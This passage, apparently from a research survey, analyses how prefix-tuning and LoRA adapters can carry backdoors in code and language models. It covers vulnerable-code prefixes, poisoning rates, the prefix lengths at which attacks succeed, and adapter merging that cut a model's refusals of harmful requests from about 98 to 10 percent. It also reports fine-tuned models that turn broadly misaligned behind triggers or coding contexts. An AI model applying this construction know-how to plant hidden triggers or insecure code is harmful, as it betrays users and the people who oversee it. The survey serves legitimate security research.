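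An arbitrary comment used as a "trigger" would therefore make no difference. Across the 18 test programs, about 63 percent of completions would be vulnerable with or without it, compared with 41 percent for the base model. Anyone who ran a security test on the adapter could see the problem. HumanEval would reveal much less, since it checks only whether code works. He and Vechev warn that someone could insert the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute it, which would still do harm if users tested only for working code.

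In SVEN, the person who loads the adapter chooses between secure and vulnerable code, whereas a backdoor has to make that choice depend on the input text. He and Vechev ran two relevant comparisons, although neither was an attempt to build a backdoor. In the first, they placed a comment before the program to label the coming code as secure or vulnerable, and the label had no useful effect on the base model. In the second, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on SVEN's dataset with these labels in the text. The labels still did not control security, and the model could no longer write working code. Because this was full fine-tuning in a single set-up, it is weak evidence about what a prefix could learn, but it does show that data good enough to train a prefix that always acts may not be enough to make the same behaviour depend on a phrase in the input.

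### What a trigger adds to the task

The formula for attention with a prefix makes the extra requirement clearer. Within one head, the prefix changes the output by

$$o'_t-o_t=\lambda_t\,(p_t-o_t).$$

SVEN's vulnerable prefix works if these changes favour insecure code wherever the model could write either a secure or an insecure version. In a backdoor, their combined effect must also depend on whether the trigger appeared earlier in the input. The prefix's keys and values are the same for every input, so they can't carry this information. It has to come from the queries and other vectors that the frozen weights compute from the text.

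The trigger might be a comment at the top of a file, 300 tokens before the model chooses between safe and unsafe code. The frozen layers must represent that comment differently from ordinary comments. Trained keys that match the comment's queries could then make the prefix act strongly on the comment's tokens and alter their vectors. Later attention layers, whose query and key matrices are also frozen, would have to carry that difference to the point of the choice, and it would have to be large enough to change the outcome. In a file without the comment, the prefix should barely affect the choice. This is only one way the mechanism could work, and there are mathematical limits on which behaviours a prefix can express.

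SVEN's losses do not train the prefix to do any of this. The KL loss keeps the model's behaviour normal on the unchanged parts of each program, which limits where in a program the prefix acts. A backdoor must also be limited to certain programs. In the general backdoor objective, clean examples provide this limit by pairing untriggered inputs with ordinary outputs.

### Poisoned prefixes in ordinary text

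Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, tested whether prefix tuning can learn such a contrast from poisoned data. They note that earlier studies had used PEFT to plant backdoors in text classifiers, which only have to choose a label, while their own models had to generate text. They used T5-small, which has about 60 million weights, to summarise congressional bills and news articles, and GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia articles and company emails. All the training was parameter-efficient, and none of the data was code.

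The attacker could add examples to the training data but could not see the model's weights or influence the fine-tuning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes the attack as introducing specially made prefixes, which suggests more control than the attacker had. The victim trained the prefix on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, and that training produced the backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues poisoned 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 percent of the training data. Their datasets ranged from 5,884 to 56,670 training examples, so the number of poisoned examples ranged from about 60 to more than 5,000. The main triggers were natural sentences about a subject unrelated to the data. The payload was a fixed medical passage full of rare terms, which made it easy to detect.

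To score the attack, Jiang and colleagues introduced a measure called Target Match. For a set of test inputs $D$ and a set $\mathcal T$ of phrases from the payload, it is

$$\text{Target Match}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\text{number of phrases in }\mathcal T\text{ that appear in the output for }x}{|\mathcal T|}.$$

This score corresponds to the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs and to the false trigger rate on clean inputs. Unlike those rates, it counts partial matches, so a score of 50 percent could mean that half the outputs contain every phrase or that every output contains half of the phrases.

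The usual measures of text similarity can miss the difference between a working and a failed attack. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a payload that puts a short false claim before an otherwise correct summary. A model that left out the claim would have a Target Match of zero but still score 0.87 out of 1 for similarity to the attacker's target, because the rest of the summary matches. On clean inputs, a model could add the false claim to every summary and still score 0.87 against the correct ones. Similarly, SVEN's vulnerable prefix passes HumanEval because the test does not measure security, which is what the prefix changes.

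At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, with an unrelated sentence at the start of the input as the trigger, success depended heavily on the length of the prefix:

| Model and data | Target Match on triggered inputs, 20 prefix positions | With a longer prefix |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, congressional bills | 20% | Close to 100% with more than 40 positions |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 20% | 80% with 80 positions |
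| GPT-2, company emails | 0% | Almost 100% with 80 positions |

Longer prefixes did little harm to performance on clean inputs. For the bills, the overlap between the model's summaries and human-written ones stayed between 0.43 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the payload's phrases almost never appeared without the trigger. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more prefix positions give the model more capacity to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. The results fit that explanation, but a longer prefix also has more parameters to store the payload in, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

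One unsuccessful attack suggests that the payload and the trigger condition are separate things to learn. When the trigger for the bills was a single rare word, Target Match on triggered inputs stayed around zero at every prefix length, but on clean inputs it rose above 10 percent when the prefix had more than 40 positions. The prefix had learned to produce some of the payload without tying it to the trigger.

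*Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning on the same two tasks. The backdoor was more successful with full fine-tuning for summaries, but with prefix tuning for text completion at poisoning rates up to 5 percent. In both tasks, the payload appeared on clean inputs somewhat more often with prefix tuning. For summaries, poisoning raised the clean Target Match by at most 2 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by more than 4 in some cases with prefix tuning.

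### What is known about backdoored prefixes in code models

No published study appears to plant a trigger-conditional backdoor in a large code model by prefix tuning. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (August 2026) reviews backdoors in models that search for or generate code and names none planted this way. It reports that researchers have turned towards attacks on deployed models and on lightweight customisation because outsiders can seldom reach the training data of large models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* does combine prefix tuning with triggers in code models, but it proposes prefix tuning as a remedy for a backdoor already in the model.

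The claim that a prefix could carry such a backdoor is therefore an inference from two results. He and Vechev showed that a prefix can make a frozen code model write more vulnerable code, and Jiang and colleagues showed that a prefix can learn to produce a payload when a trigger is present. Large code models can learn triggers by other means. *Double Backdoored* (2024) reports almost perfect attack success rates on CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 at a poisoning rate of 3 percent, with little loss of working code. It is unclear whether that training was full or parameter-efficient, so the result does not show what a prefix can do.

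The combination is plausible, but vulnerable code is a harder payload than the one Jiang and colleagues used. Their models produced the same medical passage regardless of the document, while a code model has to write a flaw that fits the surrounding program. In much smaller code models, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that payloads were harder to teach when they varied with the correct output than when they were fixed. SVEN's prefixes did produce varied vulnerabilities, but they did not need to detect a trigger.

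The sizes of the two studies' prefixes are also hard to compare. If Jiang and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, a prefix with 50 positions had about 920,000 parameters, or 0.7 percent of the model's size. SVEN's limit for CodeGen 2.7B allowed more parameters in total but only about 16 positions, or eight per prefix if its two prefixes shared the limit. Neither study shows whether the number of positions or the number of parameters matters more for learning a trigger in a larger model.

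If a backdoored prefix for CodeGen 2.7B worked as well as SVEN's vulnerable prefix, the share of generated programs that are vulnerable would stay near the base model's 41 percent without the trigger and rise to about 63 percent with it.

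## How low-rank adapters carry a backdoor

A LoRA adapter changes the matrices that a base model applies to every token, so it can respond to a trigger more directly than a prefix can. *Poison with Style* and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* both describe LoRA backdoors that affect coding requests, so the evidence for LoRA backdoors is also more direct than the evidence for prefix backdoors.

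### What the rank limits

Suppose a frozen matrix $W_0$ turns an input vector $x$ of length $n$ into an output vector of length $m$. LoRA trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times n}.$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the adapter acts.

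$A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into an addition to the output. Two inputs that give the same $r$ numbers receive the same addition, so the adapter can react to a trigger only if the trigger changes those numbers for at least one adapted matrix. The rank also limits what the adapter can add, because the addition is always a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$.

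At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$, $B$ is a single column $b$, and the adapter adds $\alpha(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the output. As an invented example, let $\alpha=2$ and suppose that $a\cdot x$ is 0.05 for a token in an ordinary comment and 3 for a token in the trigger. The adapter then adds $0.1b$ for the ordinary token and $6b$ for the trigger token. Later layers can carry that difference to the point where the model chooses between safe and vulnerable code.

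The rank limit applies to each matrix separately. A model may have dozens of adapted matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so the rank does not equal the number of behaviours an adapter can learn. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses an extreme case from earlier research, a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion weights. That research showed that training the adapter on a narrow kind of bad advice can make the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The data were ordinary text, and the set-up had no trigger.

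In that rank-1 adapter, $\alpha$ is 256, so the formula multiplies $BA$ by 256. The same paper's rank-32 adapters have an $\alpha$ of 64, which gives a multiplier of 2, or about 11 in software that divides by $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$. Anyone inspecting an adapter therefore needs both its settings and its matrices to know how much it changes the model.

### The size of an adapter

LoRA trains $r(m+n)$ parameters for each adapted matrix, whereas full fine-tuning would train $mn$. Consider a model with 20 layers and a width of 1,024, which is the shape of CodeGen 350M. Each layer has four large matrices, one of which produces the queries, keys and values together. At rank 16, the count is:

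| Matrix | Size | LoRA parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3,072 × 1,024 | 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 |
| Attention output | 1,024 × 1,024 | 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 |
| Feed-forward, into the block | 4,096 × 1,024 | 16 × 5,120 = 81,920 |
| Feed-forward, out of the block | 1,024 × 4,096 | 16 × 5,120 = 81,920 |
| One layer | | 262,144 |

Adapters on twenty layers need 5,242,880 parameters, about 1.5 percent of the model's 350 million. At two bytes each, they fill roughly 10 megabytes. The count depends on the shapes of the adapted matrices as well as their number. Adapters of the same rank on four 1,024 by 1,024 matrices per layer would need half as many parameters. A prefix of 128 positions in the same model would need about 5.2 million.

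### How one adapter learns two behaviours

The general backdoor objective adds the loss on clean examples to the loss on triggered ones. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, put a weight $\lambda$ on the second term:

$$\min_{\phi}\;L_{\text{task}}(\phi)+\lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}(\phi).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the clean loss, $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the triggered loss, and $\phi$ stands for the adapter's parameters. The weight sets how much damage to the clean task the attacker will accept for a better backdoor. At the minimum, the two gradients balance:

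$$\nabla L_{\text{task}}=-\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

A small further change that lowered the backdoor loss by one unit would therefore raise the task loss by $\lambda$ units. If $\lambda$ is too small, the adapter may never learn the payload, but if $\lambda$ is too large, the adapter may do its intended job badly or produce the payload without the trigger.

Someone who only poisons a dataset sets this weight indirectly, through the poisoning rate $\rho$. Averaging the loss over all the examples is equivalent to choosing

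$$\lambda=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A poisoning rate of 50 percent therefore corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1. *ContextBench* (2025) describes rank-16 adapters trained at that rate for Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model. The training data were science questions in ordinary text, not code, and half came with a trigger. The adapters learned to answer the triggered questions wrongly. Accuracy could exceed 80 percent without the trigger and was much lower with it.

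Both parts of the objective train the same matrices. For one adapted matrix, write $s=\alpha/r$ and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One token's contribution to the gradients is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=s\,g\,(Ax)^{\top},\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=s\,B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}.$$

The gradient for $A$ is built from the input $x$, so training adjusts which inputs the adapter responds to. The gradient for $B$ contains $g$, so training also adjusts what the adapter adds to the output. If the vectors for triggered inputs contain a component that is rare in clean inputs, $A$ can learn to pick it out with little effect on the clean task. If the component is also common in ordinary inputs, this change will raise the clean loss, and training on clean examples will work against it.

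That resistance comes only from the clean examples in the dataset. An input that resembles the trigger can still produce the payload if the training data never paired a similar input with a normal answer, and changing $\lambda$ does not add the missing examples.

The two-part objective does not require a harmful payload. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train triggers that switch on refusals of unsafe requests, unlock restricted answers or reveal who made a model. The paper covers fine-tuning in general, not adapters in particular, and its tasks use ordinary text rather than code.

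### Insecure code behind a trigger

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) suggests that a trigger can control much more than the payload in the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

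Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to find out what caused the broad misalignment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in their tests, so neither fine-tuning on code nor exposure to insecure code seemed enough to explain it.

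In a follow-up experiment, the model was trained on insecure code in examples that contained a trigger and secure code in examples that did not. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent. The experiment measured general misbehaviour, so it does not give an attack success rate for vulnerable code. The training ran on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it is unclear whether that service used full or parameter-efficient training.

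Later work shows that a similar condition can arise when nobody plants a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through the same service. They then asked questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

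| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Misaligned answers, Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Like the clean examples in a deliberate backdoor, the ordinary conversations taught the model to behave well in normal conversation, while the insecure examples taught it to associate bad behaviour with text that looked like code. Even without ordinary conversations in the training data, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompt suggested a coding task.

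Dubiński and colleagues also revised the result for one of the controls, a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset looked safe on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. The models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under either condition, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3 percent.

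In one of their experiments, they trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, always with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When the same instruction accompanied other questions, 18.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. The rate was only 3.1 percent when the training answers came from a model that reasoned first and included its reasoning, and 6.3 percent when that reasoning was removed. An adapter can therefore learn to confine broad misbehaviour to a particular context, although this test used ordinary text.

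The LoRA rank may affect how far such behaviour spreads. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained on insecure code at ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at a rank of about 50. He suggests that training a constrained adapter changes the model's general character more easily than it teaches the narrow skill of writing insecure code. His experiment had no trigger, so it does not show which rank would best confine misbehaviour to inputs containing a trigger.

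Behaviour learned by a LoRA adapter can also depend on the type of request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmful answers in ordinary text, using models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Misalignment spread more strongly to requests of the same type, such as tutoring, than to requests on the same subject, such as medicine. A safety test that covers many subjects but only one type of request could therefore underestimate the problem.

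### Merging and stacking adapters

People often combine adapters to get several abilities at once, for example in coding and mathematics. If $B_1A_1$ comes from a clean adapter and $B_2A_2$ from a backdoored one, software can add the two products to the base weights. This is stacking, and it keeps both updates intact. Another method adds the matrices before multiplying them. Leaving out the scaling factors, it gives

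$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms belong to neither original adapter. Because of them, an input that activates the backdoor's $A_2$ can produce the clean adapter's additions, or the reverse. Averaging the matrices instead of adding them also reduces each original product to a quarter of its strength. Even simple stacking can alter a backdoor, because each adapter changes the vectors that reach the other in later layers.

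Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of merging on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an early version of the paper now called *LoRATK*. They backdoored one adapter for coding and another for mathematics, then merged each with a clean adapter for the other subject. The payloads were ordinary text. One made the model name an unrelated company when asked about a particular company, and the other made its answers about a politician more negative. For the second payload, the table shows how far the backdoor lowered a positivity score that runs from 0 to 100.

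| Backdoored adapter | Company named, adapter alone | Company named, after merging | Fall in positivity, adapter alone | Fall in positivity, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 44 points | 33 points |
| Coding | 85% | 55% | 43 points | 18 points |

Both backdoors survived but became weaker, especially in the coding adapter. The company-name rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, so small differences between them mean little. Liu and colleagues compared clean and backdoored adapters on questions about the trigger subjects, but did not report how often the payloads appeared in answers to other questions, so the false trigger rate is unknown.

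When Liu and colleagues merged a clean mathematics adapter with one trained only for the backdoor, the model named the backdoor's target company in 90 percent of its answers, and its mathematics score barely changed. They had reason to expect the two abilities to coexist because, in an adapter trained for both, removing the part that changed the feed-forward blocks cut the company-name rate from 92.5 to 35 percent without lowering the mathematics score. Removing the part for the queries, keys, values or attention output instead left the rate at 75 percent or more.

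*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a stronger result from a later test of LoRATK. The useful adapter changed only the attention matrices and the backdoored one only the feed-forward matrices, so merging them created no mixed terms. A Qwen model with four billion weights refused 98 to 99 percent of harmful requests before the merge and 9 to 10 percent afterwards. The harmful behaviour therefore survived the merge, but these figures do not show whether the merged model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The same test on a Llama model provides little evidence, because that model refused at most 2 percent of the requests before the merge.

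The backdoor weakened when Liu and colleagues attached their Llama-2 adapters to Llama-2-chat, a version of the base model with further training. The company-name rate fell from 92.5 to 60 percent for the mathematics adapter and from 85 to 15 percent for the coding adapter. The clean coding adapter, which had helped the base model, slightly lowered the chat model's coding score, so the mismatch damaged the useful ability as well as the backdoor.

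Defenders can also use merging to weaken a backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger. Merging it with the backdoored mathematics adapter lowered the company-name rate from 92.5 to 75 percent. Doubling the defensive data lowered the rate further but did not remove the backdoor. The method works only if the defender already knows the trigger.

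Evidence from non-code classifiers also suggests that LoRA backdoors can be weaker after merging than those made with full fine-tuning. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes BadMerging, an attack that uses full fine-tuning, and LoBAM, which uses LoRA and has to amplify the backdoor's changes to make up for their weaker effect. None of these merging experiments used vulnerable code as the payload, so they don't show whether a flaw that has to fit the surrounding program would survive merging as well as a company's name does.

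### How LoRA differs from a prefix

The two kinds of adapter change different parts of the calculation:

| | Prefix | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Adds keys and values to every attention layer | Changes chosen matrices in the attention layers, the feed-forward blocks or both |
| Folding into the base weights | Not possible in general, because the model must process extra positions | Possible, because the update has the same shape as the matrix it changes |
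| What the separate file contains | Trained vectors for each layer | $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix, with the rank and $\alpha$ in its settings |

Within one attention head, a prefix reduces the attention weights on all the text's tokens by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. LoRA can change the query and key matrices so that a position attends more to the trigger than to the surrounding text. It can also change the feed-forward blocks directly, while a prefix only changes their inputs.

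Merging a LoRA adapter into the model replaces $W_0$ with $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The model then runs at its original speed and needs no adapter file. An inspector who has the base model can still subtract its weights to recover the update, which has rank at most $r$ apart from rounding error. This requires the base model because the merged model stores only the sum.

Storing the change in a separate file makes it easier to find but not necessarily easier to understand. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that defences can easily detect model edits that add parameters. This helps when no additions are expected, but harmless adapters add parameters too. An inspector can tell from the file which matrices a LoRA adapter changes and how strongly, or how many positions a prefix has, but not what the trained values make the model do. To find that out, the inspector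 has to look for unusual patterns in the weights or test the model's behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* examines both approaches on its poisoned text classifier.

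## What theory says a small add-on can learn

An adapter can fail to carry a backdoor for two reasons. Either no setting of its parameters produces the payload only when the trigger is present, or such a setting exists but training on the poisoned data doesn't reach it. Most of the mathematical work on prefixes concerns whether a suitable setting exists, while the work on LoRA mostly concerns which settings training reaches. None of the theorems is specific to code models.

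### What a prefix leaves unchanged

A prefix adds its own exponentiated scores to an attention head's total but doesn't alter the scores of the text's tokens. With $T_t$ and $P_t$ again standing for the summed scores of the text and the prefix, the attention weight on token $j$ changes from $a_{tj}$ to

$$a'_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{P_t+T_t}=\frac{T_t}{P_t+T_t}\,a_{tj}=(1-\lambda_t)\,a_{tj},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{P_t}{P_t+T_t}.$$

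If the prefix's share of the head's attention is $\lambda_t$, the head's output becomes $(1-\lambda_t)\,o_t+\lambda_t\,p_t$, where $o_t$ is the output without the prefix and $p_t$ is the mix of the prefix's values. The prefix reduces the attention on every token in the text by the same factor, so the ratio between any two tokens' attention weights stays the same.

Suppose a text has three tokens with scores of 6, 2 and 1, which sum to 9:

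| | First token | Second token | Third token | Prefix ($\lambda_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | – |
| Prefix score of 1 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Prefix score of 9 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 50% |

The first token always gets three times as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third.

In a backdoor, the prefix's score might be 1 for an ordinary input and 9 for a triggered one. Because the prefix's keys are fixed, a trigger can activate the backdoor only if the base model already represents the trigger in a way that raises the score.

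Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived this limit and confirmed it in the first layer of LLaMA, an open language model. They also worked out what happens in the next layer, where the prefix can change the attention pattern. Take a prefix with one position, let $\mu$ be its value in the first layer, and let $H$ be the frozen matrix that the second layer uses to compare queries with keys. Ignoring feed-forward blocks and constant factors, the second layer's score between positions $i$ and $j$, before exponentiation, is

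$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,o_i^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ho_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,o_i^{\top}Ho_j.$$

A backdoor could exploit this. If $\lambda_j$ is large only at the trigger's tokens, the prefix in effect marks those tokens in one layer, and the first two terms can then make later positions attend to them through the next layer's frozen attention.

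The prefix still can't change how the model compares the contents of two tokens, because the last term contains the original $H$. Full fine-tuning can change $H$, and so can LoRA when it adapts the query or key matrices. A trigger defined by a relationship between two distant parts of a program might need a new comparison if the base model doesn't already make it, whereas a single recognisable phrase may not.

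### Choosing a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers that they trained from scratch on sequences of digits, not on code or ordinary text. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91 percent of the sequences right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while prefix tuning with one position reached 0 percent. The pretrained model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

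Prefixes were much better at selecting a task the model could already do. Another one-layer model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions, with nothing in the input to show which one to perform, and it performed each about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one task, it performed that task correctly 90 to 98 percent of the time.

A prefix could also combine skills. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks had learned to sort digits and to add one to each digit, but only separately. With a ten-position prefix, it did both together with 93 percent accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, a prefix reached 1 percent. The small number of trained parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward blocks reached 92 percent on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number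 of parameters scored zero.

For a backdoor in a code model, the payload is the easier part. The base model already writes insecure code some of the time, and SVEN's vulnerable prefix only had to make it do so more often. It is harder to judge whether a small add-on can learn the trigger condition. A model trained on public repositories already adjusts its code to comments and names, so responding to a trigger might only require combining existing skills. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix tuning cannot steer a model towards new adversarial behaviour, but this limit offers little protection if the model can already produce the behaviour.

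Longer prefixes have more freedom in principle, because with $N$ positions the mix $p_t$ can point in up to $N$ independent directions, depending on which positions a query matches. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. Longer prefixes did make better backdoors in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because triggered inputs used different positions from clean ones. For clean tasks in ordinary text, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that performance rose until the prefix had about 200 positions for summarisation and about 10 for describing tables in words, then fell slightly.

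The first version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described prefix tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In February 2024, its authors released a theorem that suggested otherwise. That April, they revised the paper, changing the description to "potentially less expressive" and "cannot learn" a task to "may not be able to learn" it.

### A model that a prefix can control completely

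*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proved that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of vectors of length one. This domain has some practical relevance because transformers normalise their vectors between steps.

In the construction, each prefix position stores a control point $c_k$ on the hypersphere in its key and the desired output at that point, $f(c_k)$, in its value. For an input $x$, the head computes

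$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\,x\cdot c_k)\,f(c_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\,x\cdot c_k)}.$$

The input attends most to the nearest control points, so the output is close to the values stored there. A larger $\kappa$ makes the average more local, and adding control points narrows the gaps between them. The frozen weights are chosen so that the input gives almost no attention to itself, which means $\lambda_t$ is close to 1 and almost all of the output comes from the prefix.

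The theorem is compatible with the earlier limit because the prefix still doesn't change the relative attention among the input's own tokens. The construction works through the input's attention to the prefix, as Petrov (2025) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*. The two papers also make different assumptions about the frozen model. The 2024 theorem shows that one specially built model can be turned into any function in the class, whereas the 2023 experiments started from models trained on particular tasks. The theorem can't hold for every frozen model, because if the feed-forward blocks erase the input, no prefix can recover it.

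The 2024 construction uses $T+2$ attention layers to handle sequences of $T$ tokens. A 300-token program would need 302 layers, and CodeGen 2.7B has 32. The construction doesn't cover a model that shallow, though such a model may still be capable of the task. Petrov and colleagues consider the required weights highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. They leave open which functions a prefix can produce in a real pretrained model.

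The theorem also gives a prefix length that is always sufficient, but it is far too long to use in practice. For a hypersphere of dimension $m$ and an error of $\epsilon$, the length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m=8$, the smallest dimension the proof covers, halving the error multiplies the length by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. The number of parameters in an ordinary trained network typically grows as $\epsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error at $m=8$ multiplies it by only 256. Petrov and colleagues note that a better proof might give a much shorter prefix.

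A backdoor is hard to approximate this way because its output must change abruptly between similar inputs. In the theorem, the output can change by at most $L$ per radian. If it has to change by 1 between a triggered input and the nearest clean one, $L$ must be at least 10 when the two are 0.1 radians apart, and at least 100 when they are 0.01 radians apart. That tenfold increase in $L$ raises the theorem's value for $\kappa$ about a thousandfold, because $\kappa$ grows roughly with $L^3$. A very selective backdoor is possible in this construction, but it needs larger prefix vectors and a longer prefix.

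Later work weakens the assumption about special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a similar result for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. The result covers functions that are defined on a smooth, bounded surface and don't change too abruptly. They constructed the soft prompts by solving systems of linear equations, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on poisoned examples would find such prompts. They also found that the size of the prompt vectors, the number of vectors and the width of the model trade off against one another.

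These theorems deal with continuous functions, but programs consist of discrete tokens. In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single trained vector can set the model's response to every possible input token, so *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review, slightly overstates the gap when it describes prompting for discrete functions as unexplored. The vector in effect stores a table of responses, and a backdoor with a one-token trigger is such a table with one altered entry. But Petrov and colleagues designed their transformer to read the table, and they point out that ordinary models don't work this way.

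*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. On this account, no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require changing the weights. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies how many examples training needs. The usual way of training a prefix gives its keys and values a shared structure, which makes learning from limited data more efficient. Neither paper gives a minimum number of poisoned examples for a backdoor.

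### The information-bottleneck argument

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, argue that PEFT has trouble connecting a trigger with its target. They base the argument on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a model compresses its input and keeps what helps to predict the output. Training minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the model's internal representation and $Y$ the correct label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much the model keeps. A trigger that says nothing new about the label is an obvious candidate for removal. Zhao and colleagues reason that PEFT changes too few parameters to preserve such a trigger, and they conclude that

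$$I(Z;Y)_{\text{PEFT}}\le I(Z;Y)_{\text{full}}.$$

How the attacker alters the data determines whether the trigger carries new information. In the main experiments, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so all the labels remain correct. This makes the poisoning harder to spot, but it also makes the backdoor harder to learn. Suppose a model already gives a triggered positive film review a 98 percent probability of being positive. The error signal at the output, which is one minus the probability of the given label, is only 0.02. If the attacker had instead added the trigger to a negative review and labelled it positive, and the model gave that label a probability of 2 percent, the signal would be 0.98 and the trigger would be the best available explanation for the unexpected label.

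Zhao and colleagues tested four existing attacks on OPT, an open language model, which they trained to classify film reviews (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and news stories (AG's News). The trigger is rare characters in BadNet, an inserted sentence in InSent, a sentence structure in SynAttack and the wording of the prompt in ProAttack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with full fine-tuning, then with LoRA on the same number of poisoned examples.

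| Attack | Film reviews, full / LoRA | Customer reviews, full / LoRA | News, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.2% / 15.5% | 100% / 55.7% | 98.7% / 49.5% |
| InSent | 99.8% / 78.2% | 100% / 47.8% | 96.5% / 75.3% |
| SynAttack | 99.0% / 81.1% | 98.5% / 86.3% | 95.9% / 82.3% |
| ProAttack | 99.9% / 37.8% | 99.8% / 29.9% | 82.1% / 65.9% |

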